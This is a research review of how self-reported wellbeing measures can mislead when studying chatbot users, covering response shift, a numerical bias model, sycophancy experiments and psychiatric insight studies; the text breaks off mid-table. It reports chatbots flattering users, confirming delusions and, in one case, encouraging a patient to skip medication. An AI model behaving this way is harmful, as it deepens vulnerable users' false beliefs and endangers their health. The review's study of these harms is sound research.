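# Measuring the wellbeing of AI users over time when their own reports may be unreliable

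## What is measured and how a user's own answers can mislead

A growing field of research examines how regular use of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude affects people, usually by measuring their wellbeing, meaning how their lives are going. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), for example, covered about 2,000 Claude users and linked wellbeing more closely to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Researchers mostly rely on self-report, asking users questions about themselves and scoring the answers. This works as long as users can judge their own state and apply the same standard before and after a period of use. If long use of a chatbot changes their judgment or their standard, a survey can miss real harm or record harm that didn't happen.

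*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer who turned to a chatbot for emotional support. She had a small child who was often ill, a demanding job to return to and a husband she found distant. Over several months her use grew from occasional to several hours a day, often late at night. She slept too little, withdrew from other people and talked less with her husband. Yet she reported that her mood had improved in the early phase, and at first she saw no problem. She later developed a psychosis, believing that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's messages, and recovered over some weeks of treatment. Treuer and Incze are careful about cause, since stress or an illness already under way may have driven her to the chatbot.

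If a researcher had sent her a mood questionnaire in those first months, her answers would probably have shown improvement. She may well have been reporting her mood accurately, but her mood was only one part of how her life was going.

### The parts of wellbeing

In this report, wellbeing means satisfaction with life, everyday mood, and functioning, which covers things like sleep, work and relationships. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental body that publishes guidelines for national statistics offices, makes a related distinction between subjective wellbeing and wellbeing more broadly. It divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings, usually at a particular time) and eudaimonia (the sense that one's life is worthwhile and that one is competent and autonomous). It places health, income and social connections under the broader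 concept.

Only the person can directly observe their own satisfaction and mood. A friend can see tears or hear laughter but has to infer the feeling behind them. Functioning can be observed from outside. For example, a partner can notice that someone is awake at three in the morning, and a wristband can record it. Even when people report on their own functioning, someone else could check their answers.

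Some topics involve both feelings, such as loneliness, and facts about the world, such as the number of people met in a day. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They ran a deactivation experiment, in which researchers randomly assign existing users to stop using a technology for a set time. Of 625 American ChatGPT users, about half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. Relative to the one-day group, loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people ordinarily differ), and in-person interactions rose by 0.18. Both figures come from participants' own answers, though only in-person interactions could, in principle, have been measured another way.

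### The usual questionnaires

Studies across the field often use the same few short questionnaires. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being* reviews nine chatbot studies with college students, of which five used the GAD-7 for anxiety and four used the PHQ-9 for depression. Researchers mostly measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and they often measure general wellbeing with the WHO-5.

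| Questionnaire | Subject | Period covered | Length and scoring | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Loneliness | None stated in the item | 20 items, or 3 in the shortest common form | "How often do you feel you lack companionship?" |
| WHO-5 | General wellbeing | Last 14 days | 5 items, total rescaled to 0–100 | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" |
| PHQ-9 | Depression | Last two weeks | 9 items, total 0–27 | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" |
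| GAD-7 | Anxiety | Last two weeks | 7 items, total 0–21 | Feeling nervous, anxious or "on edge" |

Researchers choose longer or shorter versions of a questionnaire according to how much they can ask of participants. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial of the companion app Replika, participants completed all 20 UCLA items. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) used three of them, and *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) cut the depression and anxiety scales to two items each.

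Nearly all the items concern feelings, including some that seem not to. *Impact of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Pandemic on Psychological Well-Being* lists all five WHO-5 statements, including "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". A person who has cut her sleep from eight hours to six and feels exhilarated can truthfully give that statement a high score.

Researchers often defend a scale by citing its internal consistency, the degree to which people's answers to its items correlate. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averaged six items covering satisfaction, feelings, loneliness, support and belonging among users of the companion service Character.AI. It reports a consistency of 0.88 in the first wave and 0.89 in the second, where 1 is the maximum. These high values mean that random errors on single items matter little, but they are no evidence that users judged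 their lives by the same standard in both waves. If a user's standard shifts for all six items at once, the answers still agree with one another.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Every answer contains some error, but most of it does little harm. One participant fills in the form after a bad night, and another misreads an item. Such random errors push some scores up and others down, so they average out over many people, though they make the estimate less precise.

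Constant bias is an error that is the same for everyone. If all participants overrate their wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, the averages for chatbot users and non-users are both too high by 0.3, but the difference between them is still correct. The bias therefore doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to measure the chatbot's effect.

Differential error is measurement error that differs between the groups being compared, and subtraction does not remove it. If chatbot users overrate their lives and non-users do not, the researcher will count the excess as a benefit of the chatbot. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* recounts that G. S. Howard and colleagues identified in the 1970s what comparing self-ratings assumes, which is that people's internal standard is the same in the experimental and control groups and does not change between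 the first test and the second.

The same problem arises when researchers sort people into cases and non-cases. A measure's sensitivity is the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. Both require a reference measure, the one treated as closest to the truth. Negeri and colleagues pooled 42 studies with 44,503 participants to check the PHQ-9 against semi-structured diagnostic interviews, in which a clinician follows a guide but can probe. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports that sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85 when a score of 10 or more counted as a case. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* reports a sensitivity of only 0.67 to 0.75 against fully structured interviews, in which the interviewer reads out a fixed script. Sensitivity therefore depends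 partly on the choice of reference. Every such interview also rests largely on what the person tells the interviewer, so an error common to the interview and the questionnaire will not show up in either number.

To see what differential error does here, take 1,000 non-users of whom 100 are depressed. At 0.85 and 0.85, the PHQ-9 flags 85 of the 100 and, wrongly, 135 of the other 900, making 220. Now take 1,000 heavy users of whom 120 are depressed, and suppose that heavy use has made people worse at noticing their symptoms, so that sensitivity is 0.70. The questionnaire flags 84 true cases and 132 false ones, or 216. The users have 20 more cases of depression and look very slightly healthier. (The drop to 0.70 is invented for the illustration.)

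### Four ways self-report fails

Insight is how accurately a person recognises their own condition, its symptoms and its effects. People with poor insight give sincere but inaccurate answers. Insight is easier to check in hoarding disorder than in most conditions, because other people can see the clutter. *An objective measure of insight in hoarding Disorder* (Zakrzewski, Twamley and colleagues, 2025) analysed home visits to 122 American veterans with the condition. Each veteran rated the clutter in three rooms against a set of nine pictures, and an assessor rated the same rooms without telling them. The veteran's rating was lower than the assessor's in 47% of cases. In a clinical interview, trained staff had identified only 12 veterans as having poor insight, and all 12 were among those who under-rated their clutter. Judged against the home ratings, the interview produced no false positives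 but identified only about one in five of the veterans with poor insight.

Some of that 47% must be ordinary disagreement, since any gap between the two ratings counted, 32% of the veterans over-rated their clutter, and the average ratings were close (3.5 and 3.7 on a nine-point scale). But veterans who under-rated their clutter also tended to report less disability and better functioning on separate questionnaires, which is harder to dismiss. The association was weak, and nobody had measured their functioning independently, but it is consistent with the worry that people who understate one problem also understate others.

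When someone has poor insight, an observer sees a gap between what they say and what they do. CNN (2025) interviewed a car mechanic in Idaho who credited ChatGPT with a spiritual awakening and said it had made him calmer and a more patient father. His wife said she now found it hard to pull his attention away from the chatbot at the children's bedtime. She openly disagreed with him about the chatbot, so her account is not conclusive. But they can both see what happens at bedtime, while she cannot directly observe how peaceful he feels.

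Response shift is a change in a person's answers caused by a change in their standards, priorities or understanding of the question, and not by a change in their state. Sprangers and Schwartz gave the working definition in 1999 and divided it into three forms, which Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, set out:

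- Recalibration is a change in the inner standard. In an example that *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats, someone with chronic pain rates it 7 out of 10, suffers a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same pain 5.
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of life counts. A chatbot user who has come to care less about friends may report a more satisfying life with fewer of them.
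- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the question means to the person. A user who has begun to count the chatbot as company can answer "hardly ever" when asked how often they lack companionship, in a week when they met nobody.

An engineer can check a thermometer against one of known accuracy, but *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* notes that people who report on themselves are their own standard. If that standard shifts, their scores can change while their sleep, outings and conduct stay the same, or hold steady while these get worse. Even this mismatch is ambiguous. People with a disability often rate their lives higher than healthy people imagine they would, partly because they have found ways to live well. Ratings alone cannot separate this real adaptation from recalibration, which is a change in how people use the rating scale. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*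 raises the same difficulty for studies of patients' expectations.

The shift can also make a chatbot's effect look worse. Treuer and Incze suggest that constant, frictionless attention may raise what people expect of human relationships. A user whose expectations had risen would give the same marriage a lower score. That lower score could count as an artefact or as a real loss of satisfaction, depending partly on what the researcher set out to measure.

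Some users knowingly conceal what is happening to them. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Observers may notice nothing, or they may notice secrecy without knowing the reason for it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in treatment for a first psychosis whose parents noticed that he had grown secretive and avoidant. It took a peer-support worker who had won his trust to confirm that he was spending several hours a day in private conversation with a chatbot, which had been encouraging him to skip his medication.

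Concealment causes differential error when one group has more reason to hide something than another. In the deactivation trial, participants earned a bonus of $80 for staying off AI for two weeks, against $5.71 in the one-day group, so the two-week group had far more to lose by admitting a lapse. Zhao and colleagues also checked a record of participants' ChatGPT messages rather than relying on honesty alone.

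Even people with good insight and no motive to misreport do not remember two weeks of moods well. The OECD advises that the most accurate measures of affect cover a short period, such as the past 24 hours, but the PHQ-9, GAD-7 and WHO-5 all cover two weeks. That period can also be longer than a short trial. In *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness*, students used a chatbot for one week, and the researchers had to adjust the periods in the questionnaires so that answers about that week would not include the time before it.

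People's summaries of their own behavior can disagree with a record of it. Two weeks after a trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, the people who had given up AI for longer reported spending much less time on it than the comparison group did, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. In the ChatGPT usage data, the difference was 0.11 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants may have misremembered or wanted to look consistent. The discrepancy could be chance, since fewer people shared their data than answered the survey. The data also covered only ChatGPT, so participants may have been right if they had cut back on other assistants.

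### A model with numbers

A simple model is enough to show what these failures do to a study:

reported score = true state + shift in standards + noise

The middle term is named after response shift, but any systematic error from poor insight, concealment or faulty recall enters the sum in the same way. Now compare the average score of people who use a chatbot with that of people who do not. The noise averages out, and whatever shift the two groups share cancels. What remains is:

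effect found = true effect + difference in shift between the groups

Suppose that higher scores mean better wellbeing and that the true effect of use is −0.20 standard deviations, a small harm. Suppose that use also raises reported scores by 0.15 standard deviations, because users have come to judge their lives by an easier standard. The researchers will find an effect of −0.20 + 0.15 = −0.05, which is only a quarter of the true harm and which most readers would consider negligible.

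A larger sample reduces the noise term but not the shift. The table gives the 95% confidence interval, the usual margin for random error, around an estimate of −0.05 for three study sizes.

| People in each group | 95% interval | Includes the true effect of −0.20? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.21 to +0.11 | Yes, just |
| 5,000 | −0.09 to −0.01 | No |
| 50,000 | −0.06 to −0.04 | No |

The smallest study is the only one whose margin of error still includes the truth. The largest gives the wrong answer with great confidence.

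Random assignment does not remove the problem either, because it makes the groups alike, on average, only at the start, and using the chatbot produces the shift after that. Subtracting each person's baseline score does not help for the same reason.

A response shift of 0.15 standard deviations is plausible in size, though whether chatbot use produces one is a separate question. Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies of response shift in health research and found that most median effects for recalibration lay between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, while those for the other two forms rarely exceeded 0.15. But only 16% of the 4,868 effects that researchers had tested showed any shift. The participants were also mostly patients, and serious illness may well change a person's standards more than a chatbot does. A shift from chatbot use would matter because the effects in this field are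 small. In the deactivation trial, loneliness fell by 0.10. That result may be sound, but a shift of 0.15 in the wrong direction would have been enough to reverse it.

A finding of −0.05 could reflect a true effect of −0.20 and a shift of +0.15 caused by a change in users' standards. It fits a true effect of −0.05 with no shift equally well, or a true benefit of +0.10 with a shift of −0.15 because users became harder to please. More answers to the same questionnaire give a more precise estimate of the sum but can't separate the effect from the shift. To separate them, researchers need either a test designed to detect changed standards or a second measure that doesn't depend on users' standards, such as recorded hours of sleep.

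## Whether chatbots impair users' judgement of their own state

The shift of 0.15 standard deviations in the worked example was an assumption. The evidence on whether chatbot use really changes how people judge themselves bears on three different claims:

- Users like chatbots that do not help them.
- Users take on false beliefs without noticing.
- Users misjudge their own mood or functioning.

Of these errors, only misjudging their own mood or functioning would directly distort people's answers to a wellbeing questionnaire. A woman who adores a chatbot that does nothing for her can still report accurately that she is lonely, and a man who believes he has overturned modern physics can still report accurately that he sleeps three hours a night. The other two claims matter for narrower reasons. If people like what doesn't help them, a researcher can't treat their satisfaction with a chatbot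 as a measure of their wellbeing. If they can't tell that a chatbot has misled them, there is little point in asking them whether it has.

### Liking what does not help

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter the user mildly and one to flatter the user strongly, and gave the fourth no such instruction. On a test in which a simulated user keeps challenging the model's answers, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the strongest flatterer 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. Those who used the accurate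 version rated it as less respectful and less satisfying than the other groups rated theirs.

People's approval clearly didn't track accuracy, but this is weak evidence that they like what harms them. The finished emails did not differ detectably in quality, and people changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they used. Extra flattery didn't increase approval either, since both flattering versions scored about the same as the uninstructed one.

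*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing harm. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Some participants discussed their own conflicts, and others discussed Reddit dilemmas in which readers had unanimously judged the narrator to be in the wrong (Stanford University, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that 13% more participants were likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again than the non-sycophantic one.

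People also choose flattery when they can compare it with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and said which one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one. These participants were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

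### A month with a warmer chatbot

A single conversation can't show whether the appeal lasts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, professing feelings or disclosing things about themselves. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

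The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that corresponds to one trait in the model's internal activity. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. They used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's ordinary behaviour) to +1 (the warmest). Users can often override a written instruction through conversation, but a steering vector is much harder to override, so each participant's model kept roughly the same level of the trait throughout the month.

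After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. They rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Slightly less than half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from people tiring of the warmth, and the rest came from people getting used to the cold versions and starting to enjoy them.

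Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. This averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also increased by about 2 points a week across the trial, and rose faster with warmer models. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, so it may partly reflect the end of the study rather than a steadily deepening bond.

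Kirk and colleagues interpret these trends using a distinction between liking something, which means enjoying it, and wanting it, which means feeling driven to seek it out. The two usually go together but can come apart, as they do in addiction. The researchers sorted participants by how each person's liking and wanting had changed over the month:

| | Wanted the AI more | Did not want the AI more |
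|---|---|---|
| **Liked it more** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liked it less** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less are the worrying group, but that figure can't be read as a rate of dependence, because sorting people into four groups like this would put about a quarter in each even if both trends were pure noise. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional and personal topics.

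Wanting the chatbot more would not be a concern if it improved people's lives, but the study found no clear difference in emotional or social wellbeing between the warm and cold groups. Participants answered standard questionnaires on wellbeing, depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into an emotional score and a social score. The emotional score differed between the groups by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and the social score by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Mood just after a conversation was about 2.5 points better with the warm versions, though this advantage also shrank over the month.

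So people wanted more of a chatbot that did them no more lasting good than a less likeable one, but nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. The main exception was a test of whether people would spend time saying goodbye to the model, and those who did had also reported more separation distress. Participants reported that they enjoyed the warm chatbot less and would miss it more, and their answers about their lives showed no benefit from it. Their ability to report this mismatch is hard to reconcile with the idea that a month of use had made them unable to notice it. Still, a small shift in their standards could have hidden a small harm.

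### False beliefs that go unnoticed

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They began with 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For example, confirming a user's delusion would count as severe. If the rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also searched the user's messages for signs that the distortion had occurred, such as actions based on a false belief or regret about having followed Claude's advice.

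When the researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ratings, over 95% were within one level, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. By this method, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 1 in 2,100 contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief, but less often than average to those with signs that they had done something they regretted. The researchers take this to suggest that a chatbot can distort someone's beliefs without the person noticing.

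The contrast is partly due to the method. One sign of a regretted action was a remark like "it wasn't me", so this category selected for users who were already unhappy. The signs of an adopted belief included thanks and remarks like "you've opened my eyes", so that category selected for users who were pleased. Sharma and colleagues note this problem for regret, but it applies equally to gratitude. A user who saw through the belief a week later might never return to say so. Anthropic adds that people who rate conversations may not be representative of its users.

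In experiments, users often don't notice that a chatbot is encouraging a belief they hold. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. It also found that people considered these chatbots unbiased, but considered disagreeable ones highly biased.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes 24 beginners who worked on machine learning problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They were largely unaware of the sycophancy. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted a mistaken theory that the participant still believed. Yet participants felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic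 chatbot. They seem to have had some sense of how they were doing, even if they couldn't say what had helped.

Some users notice the problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one who wrote that people grow isolated but "feel validated in distancing themselves from friends". That user was describing other people, though, and the problem is probably easier to notice in others than in oneself.

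### Delusions and who noticed them

In published cases of delusions among chatbot users, someone other than the user often raised the alarm. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages, going back three months, with a chatbot that had suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a low fever, so a physical illness may have played some part. Her parents recognised the crisis within days, but they had missed the long build-up to it. Similarly, the parents of the 19-year-old man described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas noticed his secrecy but did not know the reason for it.

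Hospital cases are bound to over-represent people whom others brought in, but some show what patients did and didn't recognise about their own condition. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department with his worried partner and a friend. He had taken psychedelic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol about a week earlier, and had since slept for about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He had limited insight into his condition, but he complained of insomnia, one of its main symptoms.

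ChatGPT's replies made it harder for him to recognise that he was ill. When he asked what mania was, it answered that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and treated his "checking in" as a sign of strength. After recovering, he wrote, "I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever". Shah and Morrin think the drugs are a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot, and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

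Other users recognise the harm themselves, at least afterwards. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 survey reports of harm, 95 from the users themselves and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners. Raters judged that delusions were present in 102 of the 185. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people, obtained from users or relatives who considered the conversations harmful. An automated classifier flagged signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and all 19 users had written to the chatbot as though it were sentient.

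Both collections can include only cases that the user or someone around them recognised. The roughly even split between first-hand and second-hand reports therefore doesn't mean that half of deluded users notice what has happened to them.

The logs also may not show what users really thought. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can write similar things while in very different states of mind. They recommend that researchers also ask users how certain they are and whether they would consider evidence against their belief, then track how they sleep and behave afterwards. This would distinguish someone playing with an idea from someone losing sleep over it.

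### Misjudging mood and functioning

The claim that chatbots impair users' judgement of their own state matters most for questionnaires but has the least direct evidence. To test it properly, researchers would have to assign chatbot use at random and then compare people's reports of, for example, their sleep with recordings of it. If the reports differed from the recordings more among chatbot users than among other participants, that would be differential error. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues made this comparison, so their trials provide only indirect evidence.

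In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Flattery might also inflate people's ratings of their lives. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on how people rated themselves relative to the average after three weeks of use (0.06 standard deviations). Participants showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above particular people in their lives (0.11), but this could easily be chance. The boost from a single conversation may fade, or the original effect may have depended on how the experiment was set up.

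That three-week trial is the closest to a test of changed standards. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical agreement could do some damage. They made the neutral chatbot by having a model write a reply and then removing any validating language in a second step.

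People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They did not report spending less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot understands people without effort, they come to expect more from human company. This would be the kind of recalibration that Treuer and Incze feared might happen to a marriage.

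The evidence that the sycophantic chatbot raised people's standard for human understanding is mixed. People who used it felt almost as well understood by it as by other humans, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But if their standard had risen, they should also have felt less understood by the people around them, and the two groups did not differ significantly on that measure. Their conversations with friends may really have become less enjoyable, perhaps because they felt less need to talk things over, but the trial did not ask the friends. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome of the trial.

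Even if the standard did rise, the shift made the chatbot look worse. A shift that hides harm would worry researchers more, but this trial gives no sign of one. The sycophantic, neutral and challenging groups did not differ in emotional wellbeing.

### Harm that users reported

Several studies based on self-report have found some harm from chatbots, whereas they should find little if chatbots made people unable to notice their own state. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics for a month scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than people who discussed politics, a tiny difference that the questionnaires still detected. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, users who gave up AI for two weeks reported less loneliness. Ibrahim and colleagues mention surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to more anxiety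 and depression, although anxious and depressed people may simply talk to chatbots more.

These findings show that users notice and admit to at least some of what goes wrong, but they may not notice all of it. Someone might know they miss a chatbot and still underestimate how much sleep or work they are losing to it.

The severe cases are alarming, but they are too rare to distort the average in a study of ordinary users. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which would be one or two people in a study of 2,000. Even if everyone in this group overrated their wellbeing by two full standard deviations, the average would rise by 0.0014 standard deviations. A shift of 0.15 would require many ordinary users to misjudge themselves, and the trials so far don't show that they do. The average can therefore look healthy even when one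 participant is in serious danger.

Of the three claims, the evidence therefore best supports the claim that people like and want chatbots that do them no more good than less appealing ones. This holds for ordinary adults. There is good evidence that people who become delusional while using a chatbot don't notice that their beliefs are false, but for most other users the evidence shows only that they tend not to notice flattery. The clear examples of people misjudging their own mood or functioning come from psychosis and mania, which can destroy insight even when no chatbot is involved.

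## What psychiatry shows about self-report when insight is poor

Psychiatrists often depend on the accounts of patients whose illness affects how they judge themselves. Researchers have spent decades comparing those accounts with other people's observations. The results help show how large the errors can be, their direction, and which questions patients still answer well.

### How researchers measure insight

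The most common way to measure insight is a clinician's judgement. *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia* (Chen and Gao, 2026) describes three parts of insight into an illness: knowing that one is ill, recognising symptoms as symptoms, and accepting the need for treatment. Some scales score these parts separately after an interview. Others reduce them to one number, such as item G12 of the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), a standard rating of schizophrenia symptoms. G12 runs from 1 (no lack of insight) to 7 (extreme lack of insight). Patients can also complete questionnaires themselves, though these rely on people with poor insight to report on their own insight.

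The scales agree poorly with one another, partly because they measure different things. The score on the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, for example, is people's willingness to question their own beliefs minus their certainty in their own judgement. Chen and Gao cite a one-year study in which patients' scores on this scale fell while clinicians rated them as more aware of their illness.

Clinicians' ratings are also somewhat circular. A clinician concludes that a patient lacks insight partly because the patient disagrees that they are ill. If a researcher then finds that patients with poor insight disagree with clinicians about how ill they are, that result is partly true by definition.

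Researchers can avoid this by measuring the gap between a patient's rating and a rating of the same thing by a collateral informant, someone who knows the patient, or between the patient's estimate of their performance and a test result. *The Discrepancy between Subjective and Objective Evaluations of Cognitive and Functional Ability* (Harris, Blanco and colleagues, 2023) describes a card-sorting experiment in which people with schizophrenia judged whether each of their answers was right. They overestimated their performance, and feedback during the task didn't seem to correct their overall estimate.

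In hoarding disorder, self-reports can be checked against the state of the home. Zakrzewski and colleagues subtracted each veteran's rating of the clutter from the assessor's rating, then divided by the assessor's rating. A veteran who gave 4 when the assessor gave 5 would score (5 − 4) / 5 = 0.2, with positive scores meaning under-reporting. The average score was only 0.016 because under-rating and over-rating nearly cancelled out, so the average alone would make the veterans' judgement look nearly perfect.

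In an earlier study with the same pictures, 58% of people under-rated the clutter in their homes when they rated it from an office. Of the veterans, who rated their homes while sitting in them, 47% did. Seeing the clutter may have helped, though the two groups also differed in other ways. Having an assessor look around the room is still an incomplete check, because the core of hoarding disorder is difficulty discarding things, which the assessor cannot see.

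### Schizophrenia

Harris and colleagues reviewed 26 studies that compared self-reports by people with schizophrenia with test results or other people's ratings. Agreement ranged from minimal to modest, and was especially poor for cognitive abilities such as memory and attention. In one study of 71 patients with cognitive impairment, self-rated and tested cognition had almost no correlation (0.06). In another, 48.5% of patients overestimated their cognition and 39.4% underestimated it, so about one in eight were roughly right. Patients rated their everyday functioning somewhat more accurately. In one comparison with caregivers' ratings, 36% of patients were fairly accurate, 40% rated themselves too high and 24% too low.

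Two large Italian studies seem to contradict this. *Insight in cognitive impairment assessed with the Cognitive Assessment Interview* (Bucci, Mucci and colleagues, 2023) covered 601 outpatients. A clinician interviewed each patient, and then an informant, usually a relative, about how far cognitive problems interfered with the patient's daily life, and scored ten items from 1 to 7 for each interview. Agreement between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 across the items, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers class this as substantial to almost perfect. In *Accuracy of self-assessment of real-life functioning in schizophrenia* (Rocca, Brasso and colleagues, 2021), 618 patients and their main caregivers separately answered the same questions about everyday functioning, and the agreement coefficient was at least 0.78 for every item. Both studies used the same four-year follow-up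 of Italian patients, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The choice of statistic explains part of the contradiction. The Italian coefficient gives partial credit for near misses, and a one-point gap on a seven-point scale counts as almost full agreement. In the study by Bucci and colleagues, the overall ratings based on patients and informants were identical in only 51% of cases, but the weighted agreement was 92%. A correlation depends on whether the patients who rate themselves highest are also those informants rate highest. If most patients have similar scores, two raters can nearly always be within a point of each other and still rank the patients quite differently.

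That can't be the whole explanation, because the Italian studies also found good agreement on a stricter statistic, Lin's concordance correlation. It falls when ratings differ in either ranking or average level. It was 0.77 for the overall rating in the study by Bucci and colleagues, and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the three areas of functioning that Rocca and colleagues examined.

Researchers can also rank people correctly from patients' own accounts and still get the average wrong. On the overall rating, average impairment was 3.00 from patients' accounts and 3.31 from informants' accounts, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If every patient understated their impairment by that amount, the ranking would still be correct. A researcher could use the patients' accounts to find the most impaired patients but would underestimate how impaired they were.

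The studies also differed in their patients and in what they compared. Many of the studies that Harris and colleagues reviewed compared self-reports with tests. The Italian studies compared two people's accounts, and a patient and a mother who live together may make the same mistakes. In the study by Bucci and colleagues, a clinician also interpreted what the patient said and could have discounted implausible answers. But Rocca and colleagues used patients' own answers and still found good agreement.

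The Italian patients were unusually likely to recognize their own limitations. They had been stable for at least three months, and most were in regular contact with psychiatric services and a close caregiver. Rocca and colleagues suggest that this contact kept them aware of their difficulties. A person who has withdrawn from others and talks mainly to a chatbot would have less of this contact.

*Impaired insight in schizophrenia* (Lysaker, Weiden and colleagues, 2022) examined how poor insight has to be before self-reports become unreliable. It reanalysed data on 1,431 patients in an American drug trial. Physicians and patients each rated how severe the illness was. Patients also completed a short health survey that included a mental health score, where higher scores meant better mental health.

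| Lack of insight (PANSS item G12) | Patients | Severity, rated by physician | Severity, rated by patient | Self-reported mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (absent) | 309 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 39.7 |
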